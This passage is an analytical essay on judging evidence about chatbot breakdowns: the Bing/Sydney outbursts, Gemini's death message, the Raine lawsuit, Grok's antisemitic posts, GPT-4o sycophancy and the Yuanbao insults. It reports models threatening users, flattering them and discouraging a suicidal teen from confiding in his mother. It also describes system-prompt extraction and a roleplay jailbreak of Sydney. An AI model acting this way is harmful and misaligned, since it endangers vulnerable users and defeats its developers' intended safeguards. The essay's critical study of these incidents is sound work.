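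The link showed that Reddy had not typed the reply over the page, or cropped out a long quarrel or an attempt like Roose's to draw out a hidden personality. Those were the main doubts a screenshot would have left. The change was abrupt, so a theory that breakdowns build up gradually over emotional turns fits this transcript badly, though it fits Roose's fairly well.

Reddy and Google interpreted the reply differently. Reddy told CBS News that it "seemed very direct", while *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* (2024) quotes Google as saying that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses". Both descriptions are partly right. The reply is grammatical and opens with "This is for you, human", so it is nonsense only in that it does not answer the homework question. But it does not include Reddy's name or any other detail about him, and in a private chat "you" can only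 mean the user. The directness that frightened him is therefore weak evidence that anything about him provoked the reply.

The link also did not show hidden conditions behind the reply, such as the system prompt or stored memory. Readers of Reddy's page could rule out a visible provocation, but they would have to trust Reddy or see Google's log to rule out a hidden instruction. Google said it was taking action to prevent similar outputs, which suggests that it accepted the reply as its own, but it did not identify a cause.

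### Chat excerpts in Raine v. OpenAI

Court cases have revealed private conversations that nobody had posted. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, and his family sued OpenAI that August. The family alleged that ChatGPT had advised him on how to take his own life (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

The complaint quotes from his chats. In the excerpts that Roine and colleagues discuss, ChatGPT presents itself as a caring listener and advises him against confiding in his mother. This looks very different from Bing's outbursts because the tone stays warm. But OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to guide people in distress towards real-world support, and this advice clearly departs from that.

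Roine and colleagues point out that the lawyers chose excerpts to support their argument. OpenAI made the same objection in November 2025, writing in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint over Raine's death included "selective portions of his chats that require more context". It had given the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its filing that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that a full reading of the history showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death.

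OpenAI's objection indirectly supports the authenticity of the excerpts. The company has the logs and good reason to expose an invented quotation, but its public complaint was about how the excerpts were selected. So the excerpts are probably real, and they are enough to establish that ChatGPT gave the advice they contain. Even if ChatGPT also referred him to help a hundred times, that would not cancel a reply that discouraged him from seeking it.

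The referrals are relevant to how ChatGPT usually answered him, but the public would also need to know how many of its replies were about self-harm. One hundred referrals would be about 90% of 110 such replies, but only 10% of 1,000. The order of the replies also matters. If the referrals came mostly in the early weeks and the harmful advice came late, the log would suggest persona drift. If ChatGPT alternated between the two throughout, chance or the wording of particular messages would be a better guess. The excerpts and OpenAI's total fit either pattern.

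On December 17, 2025, OpenAI added an update saying that the Raine family wanted to keep only part of the transcripts under seal and that the company would follow the court's decision about the public record. OpenAI had earlier said that it was limiting the sensitive evidence it cited in public. There is an obvious privacy reason for that limit, but it left outsiders with one selection from the family's lawyers and another from the company.

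Selection can also make separate cases look alike. Roine and colleagues examined five complaints against OpenAI and found assurances such as "I'm here" in the chats quoted in each one. ChatGPT may well use such phrases often with distressed users, but the lawyers also had reason to look for similar passages, because the complaints make similar accusations that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and isolated people from their families. These phrases may be just as common in conversations that ended well, which the lawyers had no reason to quote.

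Users who release their own logs also select what to show. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent three weeks in 2025 talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had founded a new branch of mathematics. He later campaigned for the responsible use of chatbots, and Roine and colleagues assume that he picked passages to suit that cause. Researchers can reduce this selection by analysing users' logs themselves, as *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) did for 19 people, but users still decide whether to share them.

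### What a full transcript can leave out

A full transcript can contain more text than the model received when it wrote a given reply. According to Microsoft's current Copilot documentation, the model receives the user's prompt, the system prompt and "recent conversation history". In a long conversation, that history may leave out the early turns, so someone who traces an outburst in the second hour to a question from the first ten minutes may be blaming text that the model no longer had. Roose's Bing may have worked differently from today's Copilot, but every language model has some limit on the length of its input.

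A transcript that joins several sessions has a similar problem. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, published an interview with it. He acknowledged that he and a collaborator had combined several chat sessions and edited some of their own questions, though not LaMDA's answers. Readers naturally take each answer as a response to everything above it, but if a new session began in between, LaMDA had none of the earlier exchange in its context. Readers also cannot tell how the edited questions were originally worded, which would be the most important evidence in a case like Roose's.

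Stored memory can also make a transcript misleading, because the model has information that the reader can't see. Some chatbots carry information from earlier chats into new ones unless the user turns this off. A conversation that seems to become intimate within three messages may be continuing weeks of intimate chats. Custom instructions can mislead a reader in the same way.

According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot determines for each request whether it needs information from the web. Any pages it retrieves are hard to recover later because, even if a transcript preserves the links, the text behind them can change or disappear.

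The same step in Copilot determines which language model answers. Two consecutive replies in a conversation could therefore come from different models, which could explain a sudden change of tone. Gizmodo reported that Fraser's Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, but a researcher studying such a system would want the model's name and version recorded beside every reply.

Some text disappears while the user is watching. When Roose asked Bing how it would hack into computer systems, Bing began to answer, but a safety filter deleted the reply. Unless the user copies such a reply in time or makes a note of it, later readers will not know that the chatbot wrote it.

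Finally, users can discard replies. PPC Land reported on screenshots in which a user answered Gemini's demand that he die with "But I don't want to", and Gemini produced several more drafts similar to that demand. Screenshots need the usual caution, but these are a reminder that a chatbot may offer more than one reply to a message. If a user sees three drafts at each of ten turns and continues from the one he likes best, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible paths through the drafts, and his transcript contains only one. If he picked the most hostile draft each time, the conversation will seem to grow steadily more hostile, even though every word in it is genuine and he never typed a provocation.

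## Developers' statements as evidence of cause

A developer may be able to recover much of what a transcript leaves out, such as the system prompt, the model version and the drafts the user discarded. It can also rerun the same conversation with one thing changed. Its account of a breakdown could therefore be better evidence of the cause than anything outsiders can collect. But the company also wants to keep its customers, which gives it a reason to favor less embarrassing explanations.

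An admission that a chatbot wrote something awful is costly and therefore credible, but the explanation that comes with it does not gain the same credibility. A company that has already admitted the words may still prefer to blame a bug or a provocative user, and say less about a decision to launch early. Three questions help to judge such an explanation:

1. Is the claimed cause specific? "Language models sometimes make mistakes" fits every bad reply, so no evidence could count against it. Evidence could count against a claim about a particular instruction or update.
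2. Did the developer test it? The basic test is to change the supposed cause, keep everything else the same and see whether the behaviour changes. Reading the log of the original conversation does not do this.
3. Can anyone outside the company check it? Outsiders might use public posts, a published system prompt or their own access to the same version of the chatbot. Otherwise they have to take the company's word.

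### Long sessions and imitated tone

*The new Bing & Edge*, which Microsoft published about a week into the Bing preview, described what the company had learned from its testers. In sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit its "designed tone". Microsoft gave two reasons. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes tried to match the tone of the user's messages, which could lead to a style Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft added that this took "a lot of prompting", so most users would not run into it.

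Both reasons are specific enough to compare with a transcript. Kevin Roose's conversation only partly fits the explanation that Bing was imitating the user's tone. Roose brought up dark subjects, but Bing went back to declaring its love after he asked about a rake, a question with no romantic tone to imitate.

Microsoft introduced its two reasons with "We believe" and described no test of either. It could have compared how often long and short sessions went wrong, or sent the model the same questions in polite and hostile wording. It also gave no breakdown rate. Its statement "Most of you won't run into it" would be true whether 49% of testers or one in a million met the problem.

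Microsoft did report in the post that 71% of testers gave the AI-powered answers a thumbs up, but it did not say whether this was a share of all testers or only of those who voted. In either case, a tester could approve of one answer and be insulted in a later conversation, so the figure is very weak evidence of how Bing behaved in a quarrel.

A Microsoft spokesperson soon told Fortune that 90% of Bing conversations had fewer than 15 messages, as Prakash (2023) reported in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*. Microsoft then announced in a follow-up post that it was limiting users to five turns per session and 50 per day. It wrote that the "vast majority" of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

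These figures use three different units: questions in the first post, messages in the spokesperson's statement, and turns (a question and a reply) in the cap. If "messages" covers both sides of the conversation, a session of 15 questions has about 30 messages, and between 1% and 10% of conversations were that long. If it covers only the user's side, the share was about 10%. Either figure is the share of conversations that met Microsoft's condition. The share that went wrong could be much smaller, or larger if short sessions went wrong too.

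The share of users who had a long conversation can also be higher than the share of conversations that ran long. If 5% of conversations ran long, and length varied at random, a tester who had 20 conversations would have about a 64% chance of having at least one long conversation. Regular users therefore had a fair chance of having the long sessions Microsoft warned about, though this doesn't show what happened in them.

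A few days after the cap, Microsoft said it had been responding to "a handful of cases", according to TipRanks' *Microsoft increasing limits on Bing chat sessions*. This is the closest Microsoft came to giving a count, but it presumably covers only the cases the company knew about. Microsoft also raised the limit to six turns per session and 60 per day. The original cap had caused a backlash, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, and Microsoft would hardly have annoyed all its testers over an explanation it did not believe.

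But the cap made the explanation harder to check, because outsiders could no longer hold a session of 15 questions. Microsoft was also making other changes. By February 24, Bing was declining to continue the conversation when asked about its feelings. So a fall in complaints after the cap could not show whether session length had been the cause.

### A missed complaint from India

Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's CEO for advertising and web services, tweeted that February that Bing's Sydney chatbot had run in several markets for a year and that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, contrasted this claim with a complaint on Microsoft's own support forum. Parakhin did not name a cause, but if Sydney had behaved well for a year, the fault probably lay in something recent, such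 as a new model or new users trying to provoke it.

In the complaint, dated November 23, 2022, a user in India named Deepa Gupta reported that Sydney "became rude" after it was compared with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, Sydney allegedly replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you," and "You are irrelevant and doomed." A customer service representative did not understand the post and asked whether it concerned Bing. Another user wrote that the bot should be removed or fixed completely. In another exchange from the thread, which Futurism dates to December 5, the chatbot denied that Elon Musk owned Twitter and accused the user of spreading disinformation.

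Mollman (2023) wrote in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that Fortune could not confirm the replies were authentic and that Microsoft did not comment when asked. Futurism could not verify the transcripts either. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of current AI, at first suspected a hoax but changed his mind after following the links to Microsoft's own website, as he described in *What did they know, and when did they know it?* (Marcus, 2023). The links establish that someone complained on Microsoft's support forum, but that person could have invented the replies.

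The post's date is better evidence, as it was for the first Bing screenshots, because a forger had no famous style to copy. The post appeared a week before ChatGPT became public, yet the replies it quotes closely resemble Bing's scolding in February. Mollman quotes Sydney calling Gupta "either foolish or hopeless" and then "either delusional or paranoid". Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quotes another of the thread's replies, which begins, "You are either ignorant or stubborn." The replies are probably genuine, unless someone edited the post after Bing became notorious.

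Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases in its analysis. His first claim was wrong even though Microsoft had better access to the evidence than anyone else. A company may hold every log without having read the relevant ones, or it may have searched only the feedback users sent through the product. A company's statement that it found no complaints is much weaker evidence if it does not say where it looked.

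Microsoft's dates for the earlier tests vary too. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company began testing a chat feature called Sydney, "based on earlier models", in India in late 2020. The company told Futurism that testing began "more than a year ago". The Verge itself reported that public tests began in 2021, according to MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023). All of these could be true if a small trial in India grew into a public test in several countries.

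The dates do not show which model answered Gupta. If it was an older model, the rudeness may have come from something the two systems shared, such as their instructions or training data. If it was an early version of the new model, Microsoft could have seen the problem before launch. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Gupta seems to have found them in a field test more than two months before the launch.

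Mollman could still read the thread on Microsoft's site in February 2023. By July 14, 2025, the forum was offline and only an archived copy remained, according to an update Willison added to his post. Because the whole forum was gone, the thread's removal does not suggest that Microsoft singled it out as embarrassing. But readers can no longer repeat Marcus's check.

### Removing lines from Grok's instructions

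xAI was much more specific about the antisemitic posts that Grok published in July 2025. In a statement that appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company wrote that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had brought outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours. It named three lines as responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement above its core values and to reinforce hate speech from earlier posts in the same thread.

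xAI said it had identified the lines through "multiple ablations". In an ablation, a researcher removes one part of a system and measures what changes. For line *i* of a system prompt, the result is

$$\Delta_i = P(B\mid s,h)-P(B\mid s_{-i},h)$$

Here *B* is a hateful reply, *s* is the full system prompt, *s* with the subscript −*i* is the same prompt without line *i*, and *h* is the thread that Grok was answering. If the difference is large and positive, the line contributed to the behaviour. This is the right kind of experiment to test xAI's claim, and it is fairly easy to run because only the text of the prompt has to change.

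But xAI did not publish the results. The passage about the tests, which Willison (2025) reproduces, includes no number of runs, no test threads and no rates. Without the rates, readers cannot tell whether the lines acted separately or in combination. If Grok wrote hateful replies only when two lines were both present, removing either one would stop the replies, so each would look like the whole cause. If either line was enough, removing one at a time would change nothing, and both would look harmless.

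Another possible cause, besides the three lines, is a change xAI made over the July 4 weekend to the instructions it publishes for Grok. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the new instructions told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The timing favours xAI's explanation, because the problem peaked on July 8, after the update, and not over the weekend. Still, the published instruction and the outdated lines may have acted together. xAI could have tested this by removing the published instruction and leaving the outdated lines in place, but its statement includes no such test.

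Outsiders can check some of the timeline because Grok posts in public. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 is about 3 p.m. on July 8, or 6 p.m. in New York, which fits Engadget's report that Grok's replies stopped that evening. If many similar posts had appeared on July 6, xAI's explanation would be doubtful. But outsiders had not seen the outdated lines in use. xAI published its new system prompt on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so people can inspect the replacement but not the prompt that failed.

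On July 9, Elon Musk had written that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". That puts much of the blame on users, although Engadget noted that Grok wrote some of the offensive replies without such prompting. The later statement is more believable because it put more of the blame on xAI's own instructions. It was still fairly convenient for the company, since outdated code restored by accident is less embarrassing than an instruction xAI had deliberately published days before.

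### Tracing a change in training

Explanations that involve training are harder to test than those that involve a prompt. OpenAI gave two explanations of this kind for the sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) that led it to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025. The case is a borderline persona breakdown because the update changed the model's general manner rather than its behavior in one conversation. But the update did depart from the intended character, since OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy.

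OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It gave a fuller explanation on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, among others. One change added a reward signal, a score that makes some replies more likely during training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

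OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part", which is fair given what it had tested. Returning users to the previous version is a reasonable test of the update as a whole, but it does not separate the effects of the individual changes. Testing every combination of even the three changes that OpenAI named would require training eight models. OpenAI wrote that the changes had looked beneficial individually, but its launch process had no sycophancy test at the time, so those earlier results could not show that any one change was harmless in that respect.

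The second explanation is more persuasive when OpenAI describes its own mistakes, because a company has little reason to invent a warning that it ignored. Some expert testers had felt that the model was "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it anyway, partly because of good results in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small group of users trying a new version with those of other users.

Microsoft's 71% approval figure is also weaker evidence because people can enjoy a chatbot's departure from its intended character, at least at first. Users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o had liked it too, and OpenAI noted that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

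A year later OpenAI investigated a much sillier problem and published much more evidence. Its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. That is a verbal tic and not a persona breakdown, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a good example of what a developer can do with its own data. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. OpenAI later found that the word was concentrated among people who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality in their settings. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The number of mentions per response was therefore higher under Nerdy than elsewhere by a factor of

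$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

OpenAI then compared replies that used the creature words with replies to the same training tasks that didn't. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the replies with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. Finally, OpenAI tracked the words during training, both with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, which suggests that the habit had spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded.

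The evidence is strong but incomplete. The most direct test would be to train an otherwise identical model without that reward signal, and OpenAI did not report doing so. It removed the signal for later training but also filtered creature words out of the training data, so if a later model mentioned goblins less often, it would be unclear which change was responsible.

Outsiders could check a small part of OpenAI's explanation. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that, before the company had explained why, the published system prompt for its coding agent, Codex, included an instruction to avoid mentioning goblins. OpenAI then gave users a command that removes the instruction. Users who run it can see whether Codex starts mentioning goblins again, but not whether the reward signal caused the habit.

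OpenAI's problem was unusually easy to measure, since a simple search can count the word "goblin" in billions of replies. Threats and despair are harder to count because they have no fixed vocabulary. The goblin problem was also harmless and rather charming to write about, while a company may be less forthcoming about a reply that could end up in court.

### Bugs and rare errors

In the summer of 2025, a Reddit user left Google's Gemini alone to build a compiler in the code editor Cursor. After several failed repairs, Gemini wrote that it was going to have "a complete and total mental breakdown". It then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times, according to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic* (2025). Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, replied on August 7 that this was "an annoying infinite looping bug" and that Gemini was "not having that bad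 of a day".

A loop is a sensible explanation for the repetition, since each copy of a sentence can make another copy more likely. But a model could repeat any sentence, and Kilpatrick did not explain why this one was self-loathing. The despairing messages also began before the 86 repetitions, while Gemini was still trying to fix the code. He may have meant the cycle of failed repairs instead, but he did not say so. He reported no test of his explanation and had not followed up by the time PC Gamer wrote about the case.

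A spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told Ars Technica that the bug affected "less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic", according to Windows Central's *Google’s Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding*. This figure is only an upper limit. "Traffic" could mean messages, conversations or the amount of text, and a looping reply contains far more text than a normal one. The bug may also have included loops with nothing gloomy in them. The spokesperson added that Google had already shipped updates to address the bug, but didn't say whether the figure came from before or after them.

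Tencent, a Chinese technology company, gave a vaguer explanation for the behaviour of its chatbot Yuanbao. In January 2026 a user with the handle Jianghan posted screenshots and a screen recording in which Yuanbao answered coding requests with insults such as "Get lost". Tencent apologised and blamed "a low-probability anomaly of the model’s output", according to The Star's *It’s HAL out there* (2026). That explanation hardly identifies a cause, because it only restates that the model did something unusual.

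Some people on Chinese social media suspected that a human had written the replies, but Tencent also said it had checked its logs and found no sign of this. Logs can settle that question, at least for the company. Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026) adds that Tencent said the user's actions had not triggered the insults. A log can show that Jianghan did not ask for abuse, but not whether anything in the requests made it more likely.

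Jianghan reported two outbursts within two hours. Something in the requests or the earlier turns may have raised the risk, or the timing may have been a coincidence. Tens of millions of people use Yuanbao every day, so a few of them will meet two rare errors close together by chance. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and Jianghan's original post has disappeared.

The following month, after a man in Xi'an had asked Yuanbao for several changes to a festive image, it replaced the New Year blessing with an obscenity. TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) reports that this time Tencent blamed abnormal outputs in "multi-turn interactions". That narrows the cause only slightly, because any chat in which the user replies to the chatbot has more than one turn. Tencent had promised in January to work on preventing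 similar incidents, and the new incident suggests that this work either missed the cause or dealt with a different cause.

Tencent said its user was not to blame, while Microsoft had blamed crafted prompts when it responded to Colin Fraser's 2024 Copilot conversation. In both cases the developer had the log, but outsiders could not see what else the model had received.

### How the explanations compare

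Outside investigators can reduce this dependence on the developer. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of the AI evaluator METR and a contractor worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to form their own view of how its agents had hacked the company Hugging Face. The table scores the explanations for chatbot behaviour on what each developer made public.

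| Explanation | Is the cause specific? | Did the developer test it? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft on Bing, February 2023 | Partly: long sessions and imitated tone | No test reported | Partly, until the five-turn cap |
| OpenAI on GPT-4o, April 2025 | Partly: too much weight on short-term feedback | No test of this cause reported | No |
| OpenAI on GPT-4o, May 2025 | Mostly: several named changes, including a new reward signal | Partly: the rollback tested the whole update | No, beyond noticing that the model's manner changed |
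| xAI on Grok, July 2025 | Yes: three quoted lines and a dated update | Yes, by its own account, but without published results | Partly: the timing of public posts, but not the old prompt |
| Google on Gemini, August 2025 | Partly: a loop explains the repetition but not the self-loathing | No test reported | No |
| Tencent on Yuanbao, January 2026 | No | No: it reported only a check of the logs | No |
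| Tencent on Yuanbao, February 2026 | Barely: conversations with several turns | No test reported | No |
| OpenAI on goblins, April 2026 | Yes: one reward signal | Mostly: several comparisons, but no model trained without that signal alone | Partly: the instruction in Codex, but not the reward signal |

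## Attempts to reproduce a breakdown

People without access to a developer's logs can still give the chatbot the reported prompts and see whether it misbehaves again. The technology analyst Ben Thompson tried this with the stories about Bing circulating in February 2023. He wrote in his newsletter, Stratechery, that simply using the same prompts "never seems to work", and guessed that Bing was learning or that Microsoft was updating it.

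### Why the same words can get a different reply

Random sampling alone could explain Thompson's failures. Techno Edge (2023), a Japanese technology site, warned that week that random variation and changes to the system can prevent people from reproducing a published exchange. It added that some published exchanges are made up or meant as jokes. A tester should therefore expect to fail when trying to reproduce a fake exchange, and often a genuine one too.

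Bing's search results also changed from day to day. According to the timeline in *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024), Ars Technica published Benj Edwards's article about Bing's leaked instructions on February 10 and his article about Bing's hostile reaction to that article on February 14. When Bing called Edwards "the culprit and the enemy", as Harrison Dupré reported, it was responding to this coverage. If a tester had asked about Edwards on February 9, Bing would have had neither article to react to.

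By February 17 Microsoft had changed the system. Willison noted that questions about Bing got a stock reply declining to continue the conversation, so anyone who repeated Marvin von Hagen's question about Bing's rules after that date was testing a different chatbot. Outsiders can no longer test some systems at all, including the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 and whichever model wrote the replies in the removed Microsoft forum thread.

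### What failed attempts rule out

Attempts to reproduce a breakdown follow the same formula as repeated requests for a new reply. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, that chance is about 18% for 20 attempts, so most people who tried 20 times would fail to reproduce the breakdown even if the original report was true.

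The same reasoning gives an upper limit on *p* after a run of failures. The limit is the rate at which so many failures in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 20 failures, the rule gives an upper limit of 15% (the exact figure is 13.9%). Those failures are good evidence against the claim that Bing insults one in three users who correct it, but not against a rate of 1%.

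Ruling out a breakdown rate above 1% takes about 300 attempts with no breakdown. Microsoft's first cap on Bing chats limited each user to ten full sessions a day, so one person would have needed a month to make that many attempts.

A change to the system during the test weakens the result further. If the developer fixes the problem after the tenth of 20 attempts, only the first ten failures are evidence about the original chatbot, and the upper limit rises to about 26%. Thompson did not report how many times he tried, so his failures give no upper limit.

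Reproducing a breakdown once shows that the chatbot can behave that way, provided that the tester decided beforehand what would count as a success. It leaves the rate uncertain, since one success in 20 attempts is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate from about 0.1% to 25%.

The choice of what counts as a reproduction matters a great deal because the exact words of a long reply will almost never recur, but a general tendency may. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* had two copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns, and repeated selected debates with three different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random draws. The wording varied, but each model returned to a similar region on a map of the meaning and style of its replies. The paper also describes Anthropic's finding that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude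 Opus 4 moved from philosophy through mutual gratitude to symbolic communication. A tester could confirm such a common tendency in a few runs. For Bing, a tester could reasonably try to reproduce "a hostile reply", but "a strange reply" would be so easy to get that success would mean little.

### How Thompson eventually succeeded

Thompson had more luck when he followed up a tweet in which von Hagen showed Bing threatening him. Thompson asked what Bing knew about von Hagen and whether the leak bothered it, rather than repeating von Hagen's question about whether Bing cared more about protecting its rules or about not harming him. Bing replied that the leak did not bother it and described von Hagen as "a friendly and intelligent person", although it had told von Hagen himself that he was a potential threat.

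Von Hagen's question may have provoked the threat, since it already described a conflict between him and the rules. But Bing might also have threatened him by chance, or retrieved different pages for Thompson. One conversation of each kind is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Thompson then told Bing to pretend that it was Sydney and that its rules did not apply, and to describe how it would take revenge. Bing wrote several paragraphs, but the text vanished before he could take a screenshot, and his next six messages failed to bring it back. In a new session he sympathised with Sydney and persuaded it to imagine an AI that was its opposite. Sydney named this AI Venom and described how it might hurt Kevin Liu, another student who had leaked Bing's instructions. These explorations lasted about two hours, and Thompson sometimes had to start again from scratch. He found that a web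 search tended to turn Sydney back into the ordinary Bing.

Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) summarized all this in one line, saying Thompson "got Bing to vow revenge" on a German student. A reader could easily mistake that for a repeat of the threat against von Hagen. By Thompson's account, he had asked for the revenge as roleplay, and the passages he managed to save were about Liu.

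Thompson's last exchange with Sydney is better evidence of a breakdown. Sydney became upset when he called it a girl, and when he refused to apologise, it told him he was not a good person and said it would block him and report him to its developers. He had provoked it but had not asked it to scold him. The reply closely resembles the scolding in the quarrel about the *Avatar* film. But it is weak evidence of what happens in ordinary use, because Thompson had spent hours learning how to bring out Sydney and did not count the sessions in which he failed.

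### The dispute over the leaked system prompt

Rebuilding Bing's original conditions would require its system prompt. Liu announced on February 8, the day after the launch, that he had made Bing print it. Von Hagen obtained his copy the next day, which makes the leak one of the few Bing episodes that someone reproduced almost word for word.

On February 9, Willison (2023) quoted six sentences of Liu's version. They match von Hagen's except for one capital letter and one comma. One forbids Sydney from writing creative content "for influential politicians, activists or state heads", a rule so specific that a model would be unlikely to generate it twice by chance.

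Agreement between two extractions is still weaker evidence than agreement between two witnesses, because both came from the same model. The model could have reproduced text it had memorised in training, or found Liu's version on the web and repeated it to von Hagen. One tester who had extracted the prompt many times disputed both explanations. He reported that Bing could produce the text without searching, that the full text did not seem to be on the indexed web, and that the prompt had changed when Microsoft updated Bing. The first two points are good evidence against copying from the web, but the third is weaker evidence against memorisation, since an update to the model could have changed what it had memorised.

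Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, at first called the leaked prompts fake but later said only that they were neither entirely real nor complete. He thought Bing had made up some parts, such as commands for updating and deleting things, because they described abilities it could not have had. He also cited a Microsoft manager's statement that the leaks left out the few-shot examples, sample conversations that show a model how to behave. He therefore considered the leaks nearly useless as evidence. If a leaked prompt named the underlying model, for instance, the name might have been a guess, like everyone else's.

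The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The disputed commands do not appear in the version of von Hagen's document that Willison published, so they may be inventions even if the rules in that document are real. The tester who defended the leaks later recovered one sample conversation by having Bing print it in base64, a way of encoding text. This supports Branwen's view that the published versions were incomplete, but also shows that further extraction could fill some of the gaps.

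The best evidence for the leaked rules is Microsoft's statement to The Verge that they were genuine and "part of an evolving list of controls", as reported in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*. BGR attributes the statement to Caitlin Roulston, Microsoft's director of communications. She did not confirm every line, and the list might have changed between the leaks and the *Avatar* quarrel on February 12. A researcher could give the leaked rules to another model and see whether it becomes hostile. Even if it stayed polite, the rules could still have contributed to Bing's hostility, because Bing's own model may have reacted to them differently.

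### Simulated conversations and the Assistant Axis

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using models with publicly downloadable weights. They can keep the same version, run it hundreds of times and examine its internal workings. Lu and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to find out which kinds of conversation move a model away from its usual character.

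They first needed a measure of that character. They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while writing. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the average activation in the model's default character and the average across the roles it fully adopted:

$$a=\bar h_{\text{default}}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r$$

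Here *h̄* is an average activation and *R* is the number of role averages. A later reply's position along *a* shows how close the model is to its default. Persona drift is a fall in this value over several turns.

Other language models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) played the user in conversations on four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. For each subject, the researchers invented five users with 20 topics each, so each pair of models had 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. The tested models had no system prompt.

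The models stayed within their normal range in coding and writing conversations but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. This drift occurred with all three tested models and all three simulated users. Low positions on the axis were associated with messages that disclosed emotional distress or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, and high positions with requests for checklists, technical explanations and practical advice.

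Lu and colleagues also tested how much the model's position on the axis depended on the user's latest message. The message's content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They concluded that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message. That conclusion may be too strong, because messages in a therapy conversation tend to resemble one another, so the latest one also reflects the earlier ones. The 10% figure is also a reason not to single out one question as the one that turned Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing.

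Drift did not always lead to bad behaviour. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model a role and an ordinary question, followed by one of 440 harmful requests. The model's position on the axis after the first question correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, and so accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

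The best causal evidence comes from activation capping, which stops a model's activations from moving too far from the default. The researchers replayed conversations that had gone wrong, using the same user messages but capping the model's activations. Llama had originally endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people. This suggests that the internal shift contributed to the bad reply. But the researchers had chosen these conversations as examples, so the results do not show how often distress leads to such replies, even in Llama.

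Another weakness is that the users were simulated. People inspected the transcripts, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the conversations probably don't fully represent real ones. None of the three models was at the frontier or had training in extended reasoning.

### Long coding sessions

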